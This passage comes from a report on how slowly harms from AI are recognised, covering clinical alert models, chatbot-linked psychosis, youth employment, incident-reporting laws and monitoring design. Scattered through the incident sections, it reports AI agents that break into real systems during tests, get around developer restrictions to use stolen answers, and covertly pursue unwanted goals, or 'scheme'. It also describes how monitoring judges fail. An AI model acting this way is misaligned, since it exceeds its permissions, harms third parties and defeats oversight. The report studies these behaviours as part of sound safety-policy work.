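| Share of alerts that look correct | 40% | 10% |
| Share of cases that the model flagged | 69% | 36% |

The model is as good as before, but its performance figures now look poor because it worked. A hospital that takes these figures at face value might switch the model off.

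*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes adding the prevented cases back. In the example, that means estimating that treatment prevented 30 cases and counting 40 correct alerts instead of 10. The correction worked well in the paper's simulations, but it needs a good estimate of how much the treatment helps. To get one in practice, researchers have to assume that they have recorded everything that affects both who gets treated and who recovers, and no data can confirm this.

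Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues used requires doctors to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with another problem, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but note that sepsis rates stayed the same after the new model arrived. However, the old model had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so the earlier rates could contain the same error.

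A harmful model can even seem to improve if it is judged only by its AUC. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Six-month survival is 60% for slow tumours, with or without treatment. For fast tumours it is 50% with treatment and 30% without. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them and their survival falls to 30%. This widens the gap between the two groups, which raises the AUC from 0.55 to 0.65.

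Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, start with the patients whom doctors did not treat, because the model hasn't altered their outcomes. These patients are mostly low-risk, and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the model changes, so their average results can shift even if the model hasn't changed. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration by checking, for example, whether 20% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate. That share shouldn't depend on how many such patients there are. They track calibration with a version of CUSUM whose alarm threshold adjusts over time.

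The method works if, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would deteriorate. It also works if doctors do pick out the sicker patients, provided the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors treat the sickest patients among those with a predicted risk of 20%, so that only 15% of the untreated ones deteriorate. If that figure later rises to 20%, something has changed, even though 15% understated the risk for the whole group. But if doctors also get better at picking out the sickest, the true risk could rise to 25% while the figure for untreated patients stays at 15%.

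When doctors trust a model, they also leave less evidence for checking it. If they treat 95 of every 100 patients it flags as high-risk, only five untreated patients are left to learn from, and collecting the same evidence takes 20 times as long as it would if they treated nobody. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that too much trust in a model can delay the detection of its decline.

Their later simulations of the hospital readmission model also included a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment. It was the fastest monitor when the model got worse for everyone, partly because treatment had already made the model look bad. In other situations it was among the slowest. Assigning treatment at random removes the bias, but it helped only when the change affected patients on the less common treatment. Hospitals may also find random assignment hard to justify once doctors rely on the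 model.

### Chatbots and mental health

With chatbots, newspapers and courts had individual cases long before anyone had a rate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports that a man killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot on the app Chai |
| August 2023 | The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warns that chatbots could cause delusions in people prone to psychosis |
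| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son |
| May and June 2025 | US media publish a series of accounts of users with delusions linked to chatbots |
| August 2025 | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue OpenAI over his suicide |
| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis |
| October 2026 | Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee publish a count from patients' records |

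The first systematic figures from a major developer came 31 months after the Belgian report and a year after the first of these lawsuits. Psychiatric journals were slow too. *You're Not Crazy*, a clinical report of one patient's psychosis, notes that the media reported such cases first. It identifies only one earlier case in the psychiatric literature, that of a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion.

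OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But these figures have no comparison group. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a product this widely used would have many users with psychosis even if it did no harm. OpenAI's logs contain what people typed but usually not whether they later went to hospital.

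PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes a Danish study that searched hospital records for mentions of chatbots. The study covered more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, from September 2022 to June 2025, and searched for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings. This method misses patients whose doctors didn't ask about chatbots or didn't write down the answer.

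The Vanderbilt team looked at 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026 and classified 28 of them (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64% of these cases and had rarely set off new ones. For 61% of the patients it was their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it.

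The researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model with the sycophancy problem, in May 2024. The timing is consistent with GPT-4o having done harm, but wider chatbot use could explain it just as well. The study period had about 17 months before the release and 23 after it, so monthly cases rose about 4.5-fold. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about fivefold, from 100 million to 500 million, between November 2023 and April 2025 alone. Doctors had probably also become more likely to ask about chatbots.

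Psychiatrists still disagree about how often chatbots cause psychosis, as opposed to worsening it or attracting people who are already ill. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis also most often begins at those ages. If 50 in 100,000 people of that age developed psychosis each year, 11 of the 50 would have used AI this way even if the two were unrelated. Illness can also lead to chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, says that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

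Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* describes a laboratory study in which every version of ChatGPT tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts too often. This makes harm more plausible but doesn't show how many people it has affected. The most useful evidence would combine patients' chat logs with their treatment histories, which researchers in California plan to compare (UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). The dates in those records would at least show whether the delusions or the long conversations came first.

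### Young workers and the employment statistics

If a company hires fewer graduates because AI does part of their work, the graduates who would have got those jobs don't know it. The harm can appear only in employment statistics, so recognising it means dealing with all their problems.

The best-known evidence of a decline in employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. The comparison controls for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall.

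Other researchers found little or no effect on the labor market. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1% or 2%. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing unusually fast.

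The first 2026 studies fell somewhere in between. In January, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that young workers' employment was falling in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them rather than because of dismissals. In March, economists at Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, found that unemployment had not risen noticeably among the most exposed workers, but that hiring of young people into exposed jobs might have slowed.

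These results conflict less than they seem to. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment lowers total employment by about 1%, which a study of all workers could easily miss. People who never get hired may also stay in education or take other work, in which case they don't count as unemployed.

The disagreement about the cause is harder to settle. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Firms that need to save money often stop hiring juniors first. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of these effects, but it doesn't remove a hiring correction that hit young programmers harder than young nurses or shop staff at every firm. Exposure to AI is also uncertain, since many studies infer it from an occupation's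 tasks and don't observe whether the employer uses AI.

Small samples delay detection further. Suppose a monthly household survey reaches 700 young workers in exposed jobs. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 4%, and the difference between two months by more than 5%. If employment falls by 13% over 30 months, it takes about two years for the fall to exceed twice the typical chance difference between two months. Pooling several months of data reduces the noise but also delays detection. Payroll companies have far more data, though their clients may not be typical employers.

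Official figures also change or go missing. The payroll totals have had large benchmark revisions, and there is no unemployment rate for October 2025. Measured employment can jump each January without any new hiring, because the household survey adopts new population estimates. Comparisons between age groups are less sensitive to such errors than totals are, unless the errors are concentrated in one group.

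So far, the evidence that young people's employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI is stronger than the evidence that AI is the cause. If junior hiring recovers elsewhere but not in the jobs where employers use AI most, the evidence that AI is the cause will be much stronger. Finding out whether this happens could take several more years of data.

### Adverse-event reporting

One proposed remedy is to copy medicine, where doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to a regulator. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that governments need such a system because private companies hold most of the information about how AI performs after release. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose at first requiring reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leaving the rest voluntary. They warn that if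 the requirement is too broad, people may stop taking part or flood the system with poor reports.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. By the first-order delay formula, a rise in side effects would then take about 17 times as long to detect as it would with full reporting. Under-reporting may be worse for AI, because drug reporting can rely on doctors who know what their patients have taken.

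Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson studied 462 medicines that countries withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over the decades. The six years include the time regulators spent deciding, and the study leaves out drugs that should have been withdrawn but weren't. Even so, case reports were the supporting evidence for 72% of the withdrawals.

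Reports work best for rare, distinctive injuries and are much worse at revealing a rise in something common. The painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, but many people who took it were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug in any one patient. It was on sale in the United States for more than five years, until its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial comparing it with a placebo.

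Someone who reports a side effect must already suspect the product, so reporting helps most where people can make that connection. Psychiatrists could report delusions that involve a chatbot if they ask patients about chatbot use, and a regulator could have had dozens of such reports while the psychiatric literature had one or two. A doctor who treats sepsis late has less reason to report the alert system, because getting no alert is normal. Finding the system's failure to alert required comparing alerts with outcomes in thousands of patients.

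Developers who use automated review still need outside evidence. An AI judge that grades a clinical system's answers may have no criterion for a particular harm, so *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians also review new cases, including ones the judge has accepted. Hiring offers no equivalent case to review, because a graduate can't report a job that nobody advertised and the employer may not consider the missing job a harm.

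## Why legal reporting deadlines do not limit the recognition lag

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, most with deadlines between 24 hours and 15 days. The deadlines usually run from when the company learns of the incident, and the laws set no limit on how long that may take, so the lag can be longer than 15 days.

### The deadlines and what starts them

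| Rule | What companies must report | Time allowed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", with no number of days | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days from awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
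| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days from discovery, 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours from learning of the incident or determining that it happened | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
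| California, rule for testing self-driving cars | Any collision on a public road | 10 days from the collision | Yes |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025). In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for the duty to report incidents. A system already on the market by then will stay exempt until its design changes significantly, or until August 2030 if it is meant for public authorities.

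Amendments signed in March 2026, before New York's law took effect, aligned it with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) but kept New York's shorter reporting deadline.

Accounts from before those amendments disagree about when New York's 72 hours begin. CIO Dive reported that they run from when the developer learns of an incident. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a description that starts them at the "determination" that one has occurred. A developer might see suspicious logs on a Monday and take three weeks to determine what they mean, so the starting point could matter more than the number of hours. The state's Department of Financial Services, which can write detailed rules under the amended law, may have to settle the question.

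The EU's reporting deadline also may not start until someone connects the harm to the AI system. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. In some cases awareness by the organisation using the system also counts. The Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system led to, directly or indirectly, so a hospital that knows a patient has died, but not that its software missed the infection, is arguably not yet aware of one.

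The Medicare breach began on 19 June 2026 and OpenAI had it on file by 12 August, but these rules would not have counted the time between those dates. If California's 15-day rule had covered the breach, a report on 27 August would have been on time, 69 days after the agent got in. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, after 57 days. That would have reduced the permitted lag by less than a fifth, even though the deadline itself is four fifths shorter.

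Counting late reports is therefore a poor way to identify companies with long lags. If a rule requires companies to report a breach within 15 days of discovering it, a company that finds a breach after one day and reports it on day 20 is four days late, while a company that takes 200 days to find the same breach and reports it on day 210 is on time.

California's rule for self-driving cars avoids this problem because it counts the deadline from the collision. That is reasonable because the car's operator will almost always notice a collision at once. The same approach would be harder to apply to a break-in by an AI agent, since the developer may have no sign of it until somebody reads the logs.

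### Incidents below the threshold

A deadline also makes no difference to incidents that companies don't have to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
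- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The first three require actual harm, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) considers whether it meets the fourth. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may simply have tried every available way to solve the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, no public evidence showed whether the agents had hidden what they did. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skills in a closed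 environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people.

These conditions must all hold at once. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what risk its behaviour demonstrates, without the kind of investigation a report is supposed to start. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI break-in so far has clearly met the definition.

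New York's earlier text might have covered some of them. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that text included incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as a model acting without a user's request, even if no harm had followed. New York then adopted California's definition, which left it with a faster deadline for a narrower set of events.

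The words "single incident" could also exclude harms that build up slowly. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong drug doses in 60 separate conversations and 60 people die. The total is above 50, but a developer could argue that these were 60 incidents, none of them catastrophic. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* similarly argues that the EU's draft guidance on Article 73 misses harm that accumulates as several systems interact, because it is written on the assumption that one system fails once.

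SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it, so a capable model trained efficiently enough could be exempt from the reporting requirement.

The EU's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), sets no minimum number of victims. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in arguably fits none of these categories. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding, so a company could dispute them.

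OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most powerful models. The Office judged the report insufficient and, according to Fischer and Presta, opened an investigation. That investigation may not yet be formal. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts tests like these entirely outside the Act. If they are right, the EU could not require companies to report this kind of incident, however it defines a serious incident.

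### Who finds out

When no law clearly applies, companies choose when to disclose. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and that Google told the public almost two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Even a report filed on time may not reach the people affected. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the state learns of the harm but others may not. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports do little good if they stay in a state agency with limited authority. They want governments to be able to alert other companies with the same weakness.

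Listed companies also have to tell investors about important events. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how many AI incidents appear in these disclosures. They took 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

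| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about such risks | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most of the general language was not very informative, matching both the kind of technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few specific disclosures were mostly about money or legal proceedings, such as losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' robotaxi unit, Cruise. They were also slow. Chincholikar and Chawla's rates for different periods imply that three of the seven incidents in the first two rows appeared within six months and the other four within a year. Extending the search to two years added none.

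These results don't show that companies broke the law. Securities law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident can seriously harm one person without affecting a large company's finances. The study left out press releases and company blogs, where some incidents may have appeared. Most of these incidents were already public, since the database relies mostly on news coverage. We can't tell from the study how many incidents companies kept to themselves, but its results suggest that companies' filings to investors are a poor place to look for them.

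### A quick first report or a full later one

A short deadline forces companies to report before they know much. The argument for this is that people can start protecting themselves sooner. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) consider even the EU's deadlines of two to 15 days too long for an emergency, when responders may need information within hours or minutes.

The case for waiting is that early reports are more often wrong, and that the staff who have to write them are usually the ones trying to stop the harm. Mistaken reports also take up the recipient's time. Services Australia needed two days to confirm the Medicare vulnerability. If four out of five early warnings were mistaken and each took two days to check, an agency would spend eight days on false warnings for every real one. That may be worthwhile to hear about a real breach a month sooner, but probably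 not if there were a hundred false warnings for every real one.

Waiting longer to report doesn't guarantee accuracy either. OpenAI investigated for 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, and still had to correct what it had written about credentials.

Existing laws allow companies to report quickly and improve the report's accuracy later. Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later. For general-purpose models, the Commission's reporting template indicates that providers should send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California lets developers amend a report but doesn't require them to, so the first version may never be updated.

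The first version of a California incident report has to give only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to say when the developer discovered the incident, so the state can work out how long after the incident the report arrived, but not how long the developer took to notice or whether it met the 15-day deadline.

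Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first when a fuller report would get in the way of stopping the harm, then a thorough report once the incident is over. The second report would be hard to write without good records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep logs of what an agent did, along with documentation of the system and the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. An early notice would also help investigators know which logs to request before anyone deletes them.

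### A duty to search

If most of the lag comes before discovery, a law could require companies to look for incidents as well as report them. Suppose a developer searches its agents' records every $T$ days, and each search has a probability $p$ of catching a given break-in. The average time to discovery is

$$\frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The first term is the average wait until the next search, and the second is the extra time added by searches that miss the break-in. A monthly search that catches half of all break-ins takes 45 days on average to find one, and a weekly search that catches the same share takes 10.5 days. Moving from monthly to weekly searches therefore saves about 34 days, while shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves at most 12. In the Medicare case, a weekly search that caught the breach the first time would have led to a report by day 22, even with the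 15-day deadline.

The formula assumes that each search has a fresh chance of success, which isn't true of break-ins that the developer's method can't recognise.

Current laws come close to requiring companies to search for incidents, but do not quite do so. California requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents and to follow what they publish, but the developers decide where to look and how often. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to "keep track of" serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will also need a plan for monitoring them after release, and the European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on its contents. That guidance could set a minimum frequency for searches.

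If companies have no duty to look for incidents, a strict reporting deadline may even discourage them from looking. Under Article 73, a company that reports an incident late risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, but it has no report to file if it never finds the incident. Arnold and Llerena see the same incentive in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them, because companies can avoid reporting by assessing less.

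Outsiders can do some of the searching. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and agent sessions that people had posted on X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system schemed, meaning it covertly pursued goals its users or developers didn't want, or did something related, such as ignoring direct instructions. None was catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the topic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Wider use of AI agents might explain the rest. The method finds only what a user noticed and chose to post, and no user was present when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal.

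The main objections to a duty to search are cost and privacy. OpenAI's search of its old records was expensive, but much of the cost came from a backlog that regular searches would have prevented. Privacy is a serious concern if the law requires companies to search customers' conversations. But the Medicare, Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins all happened during the developers' own research and tests, so a duty limited to internal runs would have covered them without requiring a search of most customers' conversations.

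Such a duty would do little about harms that leave no evidence in the developer's records, such as a missed infection or a job that a graduate never got. A shorter deadline wouldn't help either, because the time limit starts only when the developer discovers the harm, which may never happen.

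## How to build monitoring that allows for late and revised data

A developer can look for harm before any law requires it. Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers customers' questions, including some about medicine doses. The chain knows that complaints will arrive late and that its counts will change, but it wants to notice quickly if the chatbot's advice gets worse.

### One harm and its exposure

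The chain first needs a definition of harm that two people would apply in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template that names who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Each week, the pharmacy could count the conversations in which a customer asks about a dose (the exposure) and how many of those contain a dose that a pharmacist would call dangerous (the harm). If 20 of 10,000 such conversations in a week contain a dangerous dose, the rate is 0.2%.

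Total harm and the rate of harm can move in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose by two thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. These figures are rough because outsiders can't count the conversations. The estimate instead applies OpenAI's published results for its own models, on challenging conversations, to every company's chatbot. The pharmacy can count its own conversations in its logs.

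### Fast indicators and slow ones

No single source is both quick and reliable. The pharmacy could have its pharmacists check 200 random dose answers a week, but if 0.2% of answers are dangerous, they would find one only every two or three weeks. It could also have an AI judge read all 10,000 and flag the ones that look dangerous. The judge is fast but makes mistakes, so the pharmacy needs the pharmacists' verdicts to interpret its flags.

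If the judge flags a share $s$ of dangerous answers, a share $f$ of safe ones, and a share $q$ of all answers, then the true rate of dangerous answers is

$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this correction for judges that grade answers as right or wrong. Suppose the pharmacy's judge flags 90% of dangerous answers and 1% of safe ones. In a normal week it flags 18 dangerous answers and about 100 safe ones, for a total of about 118. If the number of dangerous answers doubles, the total rises only to about 136. But it would also rise to about 136 if the judge started flagging 1.18% of safe answers instead of 1%. The chain can't tell from the number of flags which change occurred, so pharmacists have to read the flagged answers and count how many are really dangerous.

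A judge can be much worse than this without anyone noticing. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined an AI judge that a telecoms system was already using to grade database queries. The judge's agreement with human graders was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.04, while a different model reached 0.72. The paper also warns that some companies don't give their models dated version names. A judge can therefore change without its users knowing, so calibrating it once is not enough.

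A fast indicator also loses some of its advantage if its data arrive slowly. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an indicator that moves two weeks before the outcome but takes a week to reach the analyst, which leaves a useful lead of one week. The paper calls this an operational lead, to distinguish it from a lead that appears only when the finished data are compared afterwards. If the pharmacy's flags rise ten days before complaints do, but the judge runs only on Sundays, up to a week of the lead is lost.

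### Keeping every version of the record

Complaints arrive late and pharmacists change their minds, so the chain should add a new row whenever it learns something and never overwrite an old one. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes an archive of more than 170 data series built this way. Each entry includes the date of the events and the date the archive issued the value, so a user can retrieve the data as they stood on any past day.

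For incidents, a workable minimum looks like this:

| Incident | Row version | Event date | First notice | Row added | Found through | Chatbot version | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 4 May | 9 May | 10 May | Complaint | 3.1 | Unconfirmed |
| 18 | 1 | 6 May | 20 May | 20 May | Audit | 3.1 | Dangerous dose |
| 17 | 2 | 28 April | 9 May | 2 June | Complaint | 3.0 | Dangerous dose |

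To recover a vintage, the analyst takes the latest version of each incident that the chain had added by the chosen day. On 1 June the record listed two incidents in May, both involving version 3.1 of the chatbot. A day later it listed one in April and one in May, and only one of them involved version 3.1. This revision matters to anyone who had blamed the new version on 1 June. If an incident turns out to be a mistake, the chain adds a row marking it as one and keeps the earlier rows. It should also keep old versions of the exposure count (the number of conversations), because correcting that count changes the incident rate too.

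The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, already collects crash reports in roughly this form for self-driving cars and driver assistance systems. According to NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* (2025), each report has a version number, the date of the crash, the date the company first heard of it, the date the company reported it, the source of the first notice, and the software version. A shared identifier links reports that different companies file about the same crash, so that the crash isn't counted twice. The reporting order, which NHTSA has since amended, also requires companies to update a report within a month of learning something materially new about certain fields, such as injury severity.

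The public file gives only the month and year for each of these dates. A crash on 1 May that the company heard about on 31 May therefore seems to have no delay, while a crash on 31 May that it heard about on 1 June seems to have a delay of a month. Publishing the delay in days would avoid this without revealing the exact date of the crash.

### Real-time tests and planted cases

The chain can use the archive to test a detector. For each past week, it loads the data as they stood then, applies the nowcast to estimate the complaints that hadn't yet arrived, runs the CUSUM, and records whether an alarm would have gone off. It should set the alarm threshold using the earlier part of the archive and test it on the later part.

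In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) forecast COVID-19 cases in 306 US hospital regions in the second half of 2020, once with the data available on each day and once with the final data. Using final data made the methods look up to 10% better than they were and changed their ranking. Two indicators based on medical insurance claims did about equally well on final data, but one was clearly better in real time because its figures were revised less. McDonald and colleagues say economists recognised the need for such tests long before epidemiologists did.

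All five fast indicators they tested improved the forecasts somewhat, but mostly when cases were flat or falling. Only Google searches for loss of smell or taste helped on average when cases were rising, which is when a warning is most useful.

Small choices can also let hindsight into a test. A seven-day average centred on Wednesday includes data from Thursday, Friday and Saturday, which nobody had on Wednesday. A new chatbot has no archive to test on. Mellor and colleagues describe a partial solution from a wastewater study, in which researchers removed the latest four days of data from each test to imitate the time the laboratory needed.

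A real-time test can only use changes that somebody eventually noticed. To find out how much its monitor misses, the chain can plant dangerous answers in the stream the judge reads. If the judge flags 45 of 50 planted answers, it catches about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%. Eighteen confirmed dangerous answers in a week would then suggest a true total of about 20, with a range of 19 to 23. A random audit would take far longer to give this estimate, because it would have to cover about 25,000 conversations to find 50 real dangerous answers.

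Planted cases can also measure delay. Staff can submit a false complaint through the normal form, without telling the reviewers, and count the days until it reaches someone who can act. A security agency could test its public inbox the same way.

The chain has to log the monitor's verdict on every planted case before a person corrects it. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) describes a project whose developers planted 69 errors (47 invented facts and 22 omissions) in 47 artificial care notes. Reviewers finished 22 of the notes, but the surviving records didn't contain the detector's independent output, so nobody could work out how many errors it had caught without help.

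The 90% applies only to the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. If the planted answers are cruder than real ones, the estimate will be too high. Planted complaints also provide no information about customers who never complain.

### Staged release with a comparison group

The chain can give a new version of the chatbot to some customers, chosen at random, and keep the rest on the old one. Suppose the chatbot normally receives 1,000 complaints of all kinds a week, and half the customers get a new version that causes 20% more. The new version then receives about 600 complaints and the old one 500, a difference about three times as large as chance would typically produce. If a news story makes everyone complain 10% more that week, the counts become 660 and 550, and the ratio stays the same. If everyone had switched at once, the chain would have had to compare this week with last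 week, and it couldn't have separated the effect of the news story from the effect of the fault.

The comparison group helps with late data for the same reason. If only half of this week's complaints have arrived, both groups are missing about the same share, so the chain can compare them without a nowcast. The comparison can mislead if the new version changes how quickly people complain, for example by moving the complaint button. Because the versions were assigned at random, a lasting difference between the groups is strong evidence that the new version caused it, so the chain detects a problem and largely identifies its cause at the same time.

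*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes such a system at Uber. In its example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and everyone, with a comparison group of equal size until the last stage. A test runs every hour and can stop the release. Zhao, Liu and Deb tried the system on a week of data from a harmless feature, changing one measure by about 5% in the group with the feature. In 200 trials for each of four release schedules, the test caught 97% to 99% of these changes, after 44 to 58 hours on average. When they changed nothing, it gave a false alarm in 1% to 1.5% of trials.

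*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a similar method at Netflix. It compares the whole distribution of outcomes in the two groups, so it can detect a change that makes outcomes much worse for a few users but barely changes the average.

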